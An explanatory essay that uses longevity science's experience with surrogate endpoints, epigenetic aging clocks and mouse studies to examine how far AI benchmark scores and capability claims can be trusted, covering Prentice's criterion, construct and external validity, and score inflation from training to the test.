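# What longevity science's credibility problems suggest about evaluating AI capability claims

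## How longevity claims and AI capability claims are made

Longevity science studies why animals age and whether drugs, diets or genetic changes can slow the process. People in and around the field have often announced success too early. In 1889 the French physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, then 72, injected himself with an extract of dog and guinea pig testicles and reported that his strength had returned. Bozrova recounts in *From snake oil to biohacking* (2026) that calculations a century later showed the extract contained roughly one ten-thousandth of the testosterone needed to have an effect. Claims today rest on better evidence than self-reports, but that evidence usually concerns something other than longer human life, such as longer survival in mice or an improvement in a blood marker.

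Artificial intelligence has a similar gap. A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a kind of task at a stated level and under stated conditions. These claims are ultimately about useful work, but the evidence for them is often a test score or a chosen example. Longevity researchers have spent decades learning how indirect evidence like this can mislead. People disagree about whether that experience is a good guide to AI, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some background in both fields.

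### Lifespan and healthspan

Lifespan is the time from birth to death, and healthspan is the part of it spent in good health. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) explains that researchers coined the term "healthspan" to make clear that they hoped to extend healthy life, not the debility that often comes at the end of life.

Lifespan has been growing faster than healthspan. Garmany and Terzic (2024), in *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States*, estimated healthspan with health-adjusted life expectancy, an average in which a year of illness counts for less than a full year, and subtracted it from ordinary life expectancy. Between 2000 and 2019, life expectancy worldwide rose by 6.5 years and health-adjusted life expectancy by 5.4, so the gap widened from 8.5 years to 9.6. The gap was largest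 in the United States, at 12.4 years.

Lifespan can be calculated from the dates of birth and death, but measuring healthspan requires deciding what to count, and definitions vary. *Enhancing Healthy Longevity*, a 2026 review, includes psychological well-being, independence and sound cognition as well as freedom from overt disease. Even the health-adjusted figure depends on weights for each condition, which researchers derive from surveys, and Garmany and Terzic list those weights among their study's limitations. A promise of more healthspan is therefore easier to make and harder to check than a promise of more lifespan.

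### From cells to people

Researchers usually test claims about aging in a sequence of organisms, each slower and more expensive to study than the last, and most of them closer to humans.

The lowest level of longevity evidence comes from cells in a dish. Human fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, stop dividing after about 50 doublings, and many cell biologists treated this as a laboratory model of aging. Austad and colleagues think those biologists had little justification for equating a halt in the growth of fetal lung cells with the decline of a whole body.

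Researchers also test interventions on yeast, flies and the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which ages about 50 times faster than a mouse. One proposed project would test a million interventions on worms in a few years for less than $5 million, or about $5 each. A single lifespan study in mice costs $100,000 to $300,000 and takes three to four years. Because worm tests are so much cheaper, their results accumulate faster than researchers can follow up on them. A worm-testing program of the US National Institute on Aging had found 28 compounds that lengthened life in at least some strains, according to its 2025 report, *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*. Nine had some reported benefit in mice, and 18 had no published mouse result.

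The strongest evidence comes from mice. In the Interventions Testing Program (ITP), which repeats each mouse study at three independent sites, 14 drugs or combinations have significantly extended lifespan in one or both sexes. The most effective single drug, rapamycin, raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females.

There is less evidence from dogs, monkeys and people than from mice. A trial of rapamycin in pet dogs is under way, with enough animals for an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan. Two studies of calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys ran for much of the period from 1987 to 2017 and reached different results on survival, probably because the teams fed and treated their animals differently. Austad and colleagues estimate that proving a longevity drug works in people would take decades and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly all human trials so far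 have been small studies of safety or exploratory measurements.

### Why researchers seldom measure the outcome: the TAME trial

Metformin, a cheap diabetes drug in use since 1957, shows how a longevity claim grows and what it would take to test one. *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* (Keys, Hallas and colleagues, 2025) traces how the claim grew. In the most widely discussed animal experiment, male mice of a single inbred strain lived 5.8% longer on average when they received the drug from midlife. Then a 2014 study of patient records reported that, after statistical adjustment, people with diabetes who started on metformin had a median survival time 18% longer than matched people without diabetes. This suggested that the drug might more than offset the harm of diabetes, and so might also help people who don't have the disease. The ITP later found no significant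 benefit from metformin alone in mice. Neither the mouse experiments nor the patient records could settle whether the drug gives people without diabetes more years of health.

The proposed Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) trial would test this by giving metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people without diabetes, aged 65 to 79, at 14 research institutions. The investigators would measure a composite endpoint, meaning the occurrence of any one of several events: acute coronary syndromes such as heart attack, heart failure, most cancers, stroke, cognitive impairment or dementia, and death. Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues (2025) report in *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* that the trial would need 3,000 participants, treated and followed for five years, to have adequate power to detect a 20% reduction in that composite.

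The number is so large because smaller groups make it hard to tell a real effect from chance. Suppose 30 of every 100 people on placebo had one of these events within five years, and treatment reduced that by 20%, to 24. With 100 people in each group, chance alone often produces a difference of six. With 1,500 in each group, the counts would be about 450 and 360, and chance very rarely produces a difference of 90.

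TAME has not started. Its advocates have argued for it for nearly a decade and reached an understanding with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the composite endpoint would be acceptable, but they lack about $50 million. Austad and colleagues suspect that metformin's low price is part of the problem, because the drug is off patent and costs little more than aspirin, so no company stands to earn the money back. *The TAME Trial*, the official page of the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), describes six-year trials and still includes an appeal for donors to launch them. A review from August 2026, *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, also lists TAME as planned. TAME is a modest version of the test, since it covers one drug and its endpoint falls well short of measuring lifespan.

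So researchers turn to quicker measurements, such as epigenetic clocks, which estimate age or the pace of aging from chemical marks on DNA. Supplement companies don't have to wait even for those results, because US law allows them to sell products with little or no evidence that they work. They may not directly claim that a product slows aging, but Austad and colleagues observe that marketers easily leave customers with that impression.

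### How AI capability claims arise

Most AI capability claims begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Benchmarks use a sample of tasks because nobody can test a system on every input it might receive, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. People often treat a good score as a sign of some broader ability, which is reasonable only to the extent that the benchmark has construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it names. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, examines how benchmark designers handle construct validity and warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when validity is low.

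Developers usually run benchmarks on their own models, publish the scores, and choose how to describe them. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 shows "human-level performance" on graduate exams and Anthropic's claim that Claude has "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". An exam score records how many questions a model answered correctly, but reasoning involves much more than that. The brief recommends asking what the developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. A high arithmetic score, for example, is decent evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

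In a demonstration, someone shows an AI system doing one particular thing, often something no system had done before. This can establish that the thing is possible, but not how often the system would succeed. In a recent example from both fields, a research group led by the aging biologist Vadim Gladyshev reported that AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, can "discover aging interventions from millions of molecular profiles". The agents picked out candidate drugs, but as Austad and colleagues point out, it is not yet clear whether those drugs lengthen life in mice or people.

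People other than the developer also run tests, the best known of which come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) argued that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear and proposed a measure that would be easier to interpret. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimated the length of task at which a given model succeeds half the time, which they called the model's time horizon. A five-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, not that it works for five hours or can do any five-hour office job.

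People tend to drop such qualifications when they repeat a result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people in the industry share METR's chart of rising time horizons, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the chart is about software tasks.

Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's central estimate as capabilities advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic could redact confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say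 where they rested on redacted material, but readers have to take much of the support on trust.

### Where the two fields stand in 2026

Several drugs lengthen the lives of mice in careful, repeated experiments, and researchers do not know of any drug that slows aging in people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful.

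### The argument from one field to the other

The case for learning from longevity science has four premises:

1. Longevity claims have often failed because of identifiable weaknesses in the evidence for them.
2. AI capability claims share some of those weaknesses.
3. The weaknesses mislead for the same reasons in both fields.
4. Remedies that work in one field may therefore work in the other.

The third premise is important but easy to overlook. Mouse experiments and benchmarks are both proxies, but a mouse experiment misleads when mouse biology differs from human biology, whereas a benchmark may mislead because the test questions were in the model's training data. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. In at least one area, AI evaluation is already borrowing from medical research. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) applies ideas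 from clinical trials, including surrogate outcomes and testing in phases, to language models in medicine.

The opposing view is that the comparison makes people too skeptical of AI claims. AI systems improve within months, and testers can often repeat a test cheaply within days, whereas a mouse study takes years and TAME has yet to enroll anyone. A mistaken claim about an AI system can therefore be corrected quickly, and a fair criticism of one model may not apply to its successor. The two fields may also differ in how often promising claims turn out to be true. Austad and colleagues report that only about 15% of the agents the ITP accepts for testing lengthen life significantly at the first dose tried. People who learn to judge evidence in such a field come to expect promising claims to fail, and that expectation may be wrong for AI.

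Recent forecasts support this view. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made on January 14, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Extending the trend of the previous six years gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised that to 24 because progress might have been speeding up. By early March, a newer model had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, and her forecast already seemed much too conservative to her, although the uncertainty on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If she is right, a skeptic who predicted slower progress than the trend because the measurements were noisy would have been further off than she was. Such mistakes matter because governments and employers that dismiss a real capability will be late in preparing for it.

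## Surrogate endpoints: biomarkers of aging and benchmark scores

A trial like TAME takes so much time and money that most researchers measure something quicker than the outcome. That measurement is a surrogate endpoint when they use it in place of the outcome. In medicine, the outcome is how a patient feels, functions or survives. *Informed decision-making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) sets out the standard definition, under which a surrogate should predict a treatment's benefits or harms. AI developers use benchmark scores in much the same way, as surrogates for useful work.

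Many measurements that predict an outcome are poor surrogates for it. Gray hair predicts death within ten years fairly well, because older people have more of it, but dyeing it does not extend life. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming say that a surrogate must correlate strongly with the outcome, and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole net effect on the outcome.

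The second requirement often fails, because most diseases harm people by several routes and most drugs have several effects, while a marker covers only some of these routes and effects. A marker can also be a poor measure of what matters. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* (Cummings and Kritchevsky, 2022) describes a randomized trial of MK-0773, an experimental drug for muscle loss in old age. The drug substantially increased lean body mass but did not improve leg strength or walking speed. Cummings and Kritchevsky suspect that lean mass is a poor measure of how much muscle a person has.

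### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave the idea a formal definition. A valid surrogate, for him, is a measurement with this property: a test of whether the treatment changes the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment changes the outcome. Let Z be the treatment a person received, S the surrogate and T the outcome, and read P(T | Z) as "the probability distribution of T, given Z". *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks the definition into four conditions:

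1. P(T | Z) ≠ P(T). The treatment affects the outcome.
2. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S). The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). For someone who already knows the surrogate, learning which treatment the person received adds nothing to the forecast.

Prentice expressed the same idea in terms of the time until an event such as death. He wrote the fourth condition as λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t)), where λ is the risk of the event at time t and S(t) is the surrogate's history up to then.

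The fourth condition does most of the work, and a line of algebra shows why. For any treatment, the chance of an outcome is an average over the possible values s of the surrogate:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

If the fourth condition holds, Z drops out of the first factor:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s) × P(S = s | Z)

Now the treatment can alter the outcome only by altering the surrogate, so if the surrogate has the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups, the outcome does too. Prentice added one more assumption to allow the inference from a changed surrogate to a changed outcome. Without it, the effects of changes in the surrogate could in principle cancel out and leave the average risk unchanged.

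Hardly any real marker meets this standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that a small trial can miss a treatment effect that the marker doesn't capture. A marker can also pass for one treatment and fail for another, so one pass doesn't certify it for every treatment. It is still useful to ask of any proxy whether, given the reading, it would help to know how the reading came about.

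### A failure and a success

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and patients who have many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. Doctors reasonably expected such drugs to save lives and, according to DeMets and colleagues, came to prescribe them off-label to hundreds of thousands of patients a year.

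The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. The investigators randomized only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate had already responded in every participant. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died that way, compared with 16 on placebo.

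The CAST results clearly violate the fourth condition. A doctor who knew only that a patient's extra beats had stopped would have predicted a lower risk of death, but a doctor who also knew that flecainide had stopped them should have predicted a higher one. The correlation between extra beats and sudden death was real, but it came from patients who were not taking the drugs.

Hip bone density is the standard contrast. In December 2025 the FDA accepted the percentage change in total hip bone density over 24 months as a validated surrogate for fractures in late-stage trials of osteoporosis drugs in postmenopausal women (FDA, 2025). According to Cummings and Kritchevsky, the older trials, which counted fractures, typically enrolled 5,000 to 10,000 women for three to five years. They expected that a few hundred women over two years would be enough once the FDA accepted the surrogate.

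Bone density had a kind of evidence that the heart drugs never had. Many randomized trials had recorded both bone density and fractures, so researchers could plot each drug's effect on density against its effect on fractures, with one point per trial. Cummings and Kritchevsky cite an R² of 0.73 for hip fractures, which means that differences in density gains account for 73% of the variation between trials in how much the drugs reduced hip fractures. A newer analysis from the same line of research found a weaker fit between 24-month density changes and hip fractures, with an R² of 0.41 and a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.65, so even a validated surrogate can leave much of the variation unexplained. *Proxy Praxis*, by the think tank IFP, reports that the project took 12 years from its start to the FDA's decision, and describes bone density as the first and only surrogate to qualify under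 the agency's program for pivotal trials.

Surrogates can lead researchers to miss a real benefit as well as to see a false one. Cancer researchers often use the time until a tumor grows as a surrogate for survival. DeMets and colleagues discuss a review of 24 randomized trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumors. In those trials, the effect on time to tumor growth correlated only modestly (0.42) with the effect on survival. DeMets and colleagues think the measure misses the drugs' longer-term effects. Anyone who judged the drugs by this surrogate alone would have risked giving up on some that worked.

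### How researchers build an epigenetic clock

Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, and at many sites the share of DNA copies that carry a tag drifts with age. A laboratory can read hundreds of thousands of such sites from one blood sample. To build a clock, researchers take samples from many people of known age and fit a formula, in its simplest form:

estimated age = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + bₖmₖ

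Each m is the tagged share at one site, and each b is a weight. Because there are far more sites than people, an ordinary regression could fit the training sample perfectly and then predict poorly for everyone else. Researchers therefore use penalized regression, which penalizes each weight and so reduces most of them to zero.

Researchers fitted the first clocks, such as Steve Horvath's and Gregory Hannum's, to calendar age. A perfect clock of that kind would be useless for measuring health, since it would return a person's calendar age whether the person was well or dying. Only the errors are of medical interest. If a clock puts a 60-year-old at 65, researchers hope the extra five years reflect poor health and not just noise.

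Later clocks are designed to measure health directly. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers trained PhenoAge and GrimAge to predict illness and death, and trained the Dunedin clocks on how fast people's other biomarkers had changed over the years. PC clocks rebuild the older formulas from patterns that many sites share, so a bad reading at one site matters less. Retesting could move a person's result by 0.9 to 2.4 years with the original clocks, but by only 0.3 to 0.8 years with the PC versions.

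Training a clock on deaths helps it meet Prentice's third condition, that the surrogate predict the outcome, but not the fourth, that it capture the treatment's full effect on the outcome. The training data come from people living their ordinary lives, and a drug may change the tags through a mechanism that does not operate in ordinary life.

### The TRIIM trial

*Reversal of epigenetic aging and immunosenescent trends in humans* (Fahy, Brooke and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known claim that a treatment turned back an epigenetic clock. In the TRIIM trial, which ran from 2015 to 2017, nine healthy men aged 51 to 65 took growth hormone for a year to try to regrow the thymus, an organ that produces immune cells and shrinks with age. They also took metformin and the hormone DHEA because growth hormone tends to raise insulin, and these drugs were meant to counter that.

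After a year, the men's average epigenetic age was about 1.5 years lower than at the start. Fahy and colleagues also give a larger figure, 2.5 years "compared to no treatment", but TRIIM had no untreated group. The extra year is the length of the trial, and counting it assumes that the men would have aged exactly one year on the clocks without treatment.

Some of the results favor a real change. All four clocks moved in the same direction, and on GrimAge a drop of about two years remained six months after treatment stopped. The timing is harder to interpret. Epigenetic age, relative to calendar age, fell at a rate of 1.6 years per year over the first nine months and 6.5 years per year over the last three. Fahy and colleagues read this as a treatment effect that sped up, but anything unusual about the last round of samples could produce the same pattern, and there were no untreated men to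 compare with. The clocks also differed before treatment, when the men averaged 2.8 years below their calendar age on GrimAge and 17.5 years below it on PhenoAge. A constant offset cancels out in a before-and-after comparison, so this difference doesn't refute the reversal, but it makes the years hard to take literally.

A control group could have shown whether the treatment moved the clocks, but not whether the men would live longer. The paper describes its result as the first report of an increase in *predicted* human lifespan. That prediction is based on people who were not taking growth hormone, just as the forecast about extra heartbeats was based on people who were not taking flecainide. Growth hormone has other effects, and the researchers were concerned that it might make early prostate cancers grow, so they tracked that risk throughout. The indicators they used improved, but those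 were blood markers too. The clock results may also reflect a change in the mix of immune cells in the blood, since the clocks read DNA from blood cells and the treatment was meant to change that mix. The Horvath result held up after the team adjusted for several cell measurements, which partly addresses this concern.

### What the 2026 studies found

Nine men are too few to judge epigenetic clocks by. In *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026) assembled TranslAGE, a database of 51 human studies of drugs, diets, exercise programs, supplements and medical procedures, and calculated the same 16 clocks for each study. Previously, every research team had chosen its own clocks, so when two studies got different results, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the treatment or only from the choice of clock.

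Across the 16 clocks, 19 interventions significantly lowered epigenetic age, five raised it and 26 did neither (the paper's counts come to 50). After correction for the number of tests, 13 of the decreases and three of the increases remained significant. The average effect was small, at −0.06 on a standardized scale where 1 is roughly the normal spread among people of the same age. Drugs had larger effects than lifestyle changes. The older clocks rose and fell without much pattern, whereas DunedinPACE fell in 16 interventions and rose in one. Two kinds of Mediterranean diet lowered similar sets of clocks to each other, and anti-inflammatory drugs called TNF blockers lowered similar sets in patients with different autoimmune diseases. Five studies of senolytics, drugs meant to clear worn-out cells, gave inconsistent results.

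There is reason to discount these numbers somewhat. The main analysis compares people before and after treatment, without comparing them to untreated people, so it shares TRIIM's central weakness at a larger scale. The test behind the count of 19 also treats the 16 clocks as independent evidence, although they use the same blood samples and overlap heavily, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Some authors work for TruDiagnostic, a company that sells epigenetic tests and supplied part of the data. More basically, a clock does well in this study if it falls in response to treatments that people hope will slow aging, which bears on Prentice's second condition. Sehgal and colleagues are clear about this, and call responsiveness a prerequisite for a surrogate.

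Borrus and colleagues, an overlapping team, examined how often other clocks confirm a reported reversal. They took three studies in which one clock had shown a significant drop: an eight-week program of diet, supplements and exercise (19 people), two years of folic acid and vitamin B12 (14 people), and 18 months of a low-carbohydrate diet with exercise (30 people). When they calculated 11 more clocks for each study, none showed a significant change in the same direction.

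To learn what a real change would look like, they examined events that should make people biologically older: major surgery, cancer treatment and COVID-19. In each case, at least four of the 12 clocks rose significantly. Clocks trained on mortality or the pace of aging did so in 16 of 18 tests, compared with three of 18 for clocks trained on calendar age. One calendar-age clock showed patients getting younger after radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The team used these findings to set three conditions for trusting a result: the low-noise PC clocks respond, the mortality and pace-of-aging clocks respond, and several clocks move in the same direction.

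This is good advice for spotting flukes, and it explains why a study that reports a single clock should carry little weight. But the surgery samples were taken one day after the operation, and earlier work had found that such increases reverse. If a clock's reading can rise overnight and then fall again, at least part of what it measures looks more like acute stress than accumulated aging. When several clocks agree, it is more likely that something in the blood has changed, but that change may not matter for health.

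A third paper suggests how easily something in the blood can change. Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks and Implications for Disease Prognosis*, tested 18 biomarkers for consistency, using the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within the same person)

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means that repeat measurements agree perfectly, and an ICC of 0.5 means that half the variation comes from differences between repeat measurements of the same person. Most clocks scored above 0.9 when laboratories ran the same blood sample twice, but the figure fell to between about 0.4 and 0.7 when researchers drew new blood from the same people hours or days later. In one experiment, 34 young adults gave blood four times in an afternoon, with a stressful task in between,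 and the ICCs for DunedinPACE and GrimAge were both below 0.5. Clocks that were more reliable when the same sample was rerun were no more reliable across repeat blood draws (the correlation was 0.02).

The figures may overstate the problem a little. Nearly everyone in the repeat-draw experiments was young, and the ICC is low when people are very similar, even if each person's result varies only slightly. Except for a week at high altitude, the disturbances also did not consistently shift results in one direction. A large randomized trial would average them out, but they are much less likely to average out in a study of nine or 14 people.

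### The case for clocks

Clocks can still be informative. Vetter, Junge and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing fourteen consensus biomarkers of aging*, followed older residents of Berlin and compared 14 measures that an expert panel had picked as suitable for testing interventions. DunedinPACE was the strongest predictor of death, after adjustment for age, sex, lifestyle and ancestry. Blood pressure and walking speed, two long-established health measures, did not predict death in this group.

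The predictions were far from precise. A model that combined DunedinPACE with muscle mass and a balance test had a C-index of 0.63, meaning that in 63% of comparable pairs it assigned the higher risk to the person who died first, compared with 50% expected by chance. Still, a blood test that predicts death better than blood pressure does must contain information about health.

A clock can also be useful without being a surrogate, and skeptics who dismiss clocks altogether give up that use. DeMets and colleagues accept unvalidated markers as the main measure in proof-of-concept trials, which test whether a treatment has any biological effect. Suppose a company has ten candidate drugs and money for one large trial. If clocks are even modestly informative, using them to choose a drug is better than choosing blindly, and the large trial will expose a bad choice before patients rely on it.

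Aging clocks lack the kind of plot that established bone density as a surrogate. Cummings and Kritchevsky argue that researchers would need trials in which a treatment both improved people's health and changed the clock, and would then have to check whether larger changes in the clock went with larger improvements in health. No drug is known to slow aging in people, so there are no data to plot yet. Researchers need a surrogate because outcome trials are so slow, but they can't validate one without running those trials.

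### Benchmark scores as surrogates

For a benchmark, S is the score, T is the useful work a system does, and Z is whatever changed the system, such as more computing power, a better algorithm, or a month of practice on questions like those in the test. Prentice's fourth condition is then demanding, because it requires two systems with the same score to do equally useful work on average, however they got that score.

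AI researchers more often ask about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. This concept comes from psychological testing and differs from validity as a surrogate. Bone density, for example, is a valid surrogate for fractures even though it does not measure them. A benchmark could likewise predict performance at useful work without measuring anything that should be called "reasoning". It could also measure reasoning quite well but predict little about work, which takes other abilities too.

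*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark can support narrower claims even if it fails to measure reasoning. A flaw in a benchmark is therefore no reason to discard it. For example, a good score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, even if it doesn't establish expert-level reasoning.

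*Measuring what Matters* looked at how benchmark designers deal with these issues. The researchers used keywords, then a language model, then 29 expert reviewers to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. They broke each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and a benchmark can go wrong in any of the three. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

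Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Convenient questions can also subtly distort a score. If a benchmark takes problems from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score won't predict how a model performs with harder numbers.

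The review's measurements are fairly imprecise. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the decimals in the review's percentages mean little. It also covers papers only up to 2024. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), overstates the finding by saying that around half of benchmarks measure abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". A paper can define harmlessness clearly even if other researchers define it differently. The press release also gives a good example of how a test can understate a model's ability, which happens when the model solves a puzzle but gets a complicated answer format wrong.

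*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that no longer separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were distinct abilities and the benchmarks measured them, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. A shared scoring method predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, especially when another language model did the grading. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other tests of bias. This makes sense because its questions ask the model to notice that a short passage doesn't contain the answer, and a model can fail them through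 carelessness as well as prejudice.

The scores still mean something. The most likely reason that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks agree is that some models are better at nearly everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out this general ability. If so, a benchmark's ranking of models is informative even though its label is unreliable. As with epigenetic clocks, agreement among many benchmarks is good evidence that they measure something in common, but it doesn't show what that is.

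### Why training for the test breaks the link

Salaudeen and colleagues note that when a new method raises scores on several benchmarks, it also tends to help on new, real tasks. So scores track ability across models at least some of the time. They become a less reliable measure when a developer sets out to raise a particular score.

A benchmark score reflects both ability and test-specific skills, such as familiarity with the question style or recurring tricks. When nobody trains for the test, these skills contribute little and vary little between models, so differences in score mostly reflect differences in ability. Training for the test makes test-specific skills contribute more. This can happen even if no test questions leak into the training data, because a developer can keep whatever training raises the score. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical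 pattern tends to break down once people use it to control outcomes.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the logic as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M of a set of models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Even the modest inference that a model will do as well on new questions of the same kind requires, among other things, that the test data be independent of the models. A developer who selects training methods by their effect on the test weakens that assumption, and this can't be seen from the score itself.

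In an invented example, four models can do 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the jobs in a workplace. Their developers then train them for a benchmark by different amounts, and this training doesn't make them any better at the jobs.

| Model | Jobs it can do | Score before drilling | Points from drilling | Score after drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 65 | 90% |
| B | 40% | 35% | 45 | 80% |
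| C | 60% | 55% | 30 | 85% |
| D | 80% | 85% | 0 | 85% |

Before drilling, the correlation between score and jobs is 0.98, so the benchmark looks like an excellent guide. After drilling, the correlation is −0.32, and the weakest model has the highest score. Prentice's fourth condition fails because C and D both score 85%, but a buyer who knew that C was drilled and D wasn't would choose D.

The same table can describe an aging clock if A to D are four 70-year-olds and every figure is divided by ten to give years. The second column is then the number of extra healthy years each person can expect, from two to eight, and the third is how many years below 70 the clock estimates each person's age to be. Drilling corresponds to taking a supplement that changes the chemical tags the clock measures but has no effect on health. Person A takes the most and comes out nine years "younger", but can still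 expect only two extra healthy years. This can happen without any cheating by the seller, because a company that tries many supplements and keeps the one that lowers the clock's estimate most will tend to pick one that acts on the clock's peculiarities.

A benchmark can remain a good way to choose between models while exaggerating how fast they are improving, so checking the correlation is not enough. If drilling had added ten points to every model's score, the correlation would have stayed at 0.98 and the ranking would have been right, but none of the gain would have reflected greater ability.

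The example is deliberately extreme, because practice for a test usually teaches something. If a third of model A's 65 points came from real ability, a skeptic who dismissed the whole gain would be wrong too. You can't tell from the score how much of the gain came from real ability. To find out, someone has to give the model actual jobs or a new test that its developer did not train for.

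## External validity: from mice to people and from tests to real work

Testing a model on actual jobs avoids the problem of training for the test, but those jobs may differ from the ones other people need done. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other subjects, tasks and settings. Good construct validity doesn't guarantee it. A lifespan study in mice has nearly perfect construct validity, because the researchers want to know how long the mice live and they count the days. Even an exact count can be a poor guide to how long people would live.

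Some simple algebra shows how an accurate test can mislead. Let s(x) be an AI model's success rate on tasks of kind x, and let P(x) be the share of all tasks that are of that kind. Then:

average success = Σ s(x) × P(x)

Suppose a model completes 90% of tidy, well-specified tasks and 30% of messy ones. On a benchmark with nine tidy tasks for every messy one, it scores 84%. In an office where 70% of the tasks are messy, the same model completes 48%. The results differ only because the mix of tasks differs. An employer who knew both success rates and the office's mix of tasks could have predicted the 48%. The employer can't make this calculation if the benchmark contains no messy tasks, and the result will be wrong if something about the office, such as missing files, lowers the success rates themselves.

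The formula also applies to a drug if x is a kind of patient and s(x) is the drug's effect on such patients. When researchers apply results from one group of people to another, they can often adjust for a different mix of ages or illnesses. They can't adjust mouse results this way, because no mix of mice represents a human population, so they have to judge whether the drug would have a similar effect in a different species.

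### What mice share with people

Mice are a reasonable place to start research on human aging because they have the same major organs as people and also lose strength, coordination and memory with age. The biologist Matt Kaeberlein told National Geographic in September 2026 that mice and rats are among the most useful laboratory models for studying aging over a whole lifespan. The magazine found that experts disagreed, however, about how well such results carry over to people.

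Most laboratory mice die of cancer, whereas heart disease and stroke kill a large share of people. Suppose cancer causes 80% of deaths in a mouse colony and 25% of deaths in a human population, and a drug halves cancer deaths but has no other effect. The overall death rate falls by 40% in the mice but only 12.5% in the people, even though the drug works equally well against cancer in both. A lifespan gain in mice is therefore more promising for people if the drug also delays deaths from other causes.

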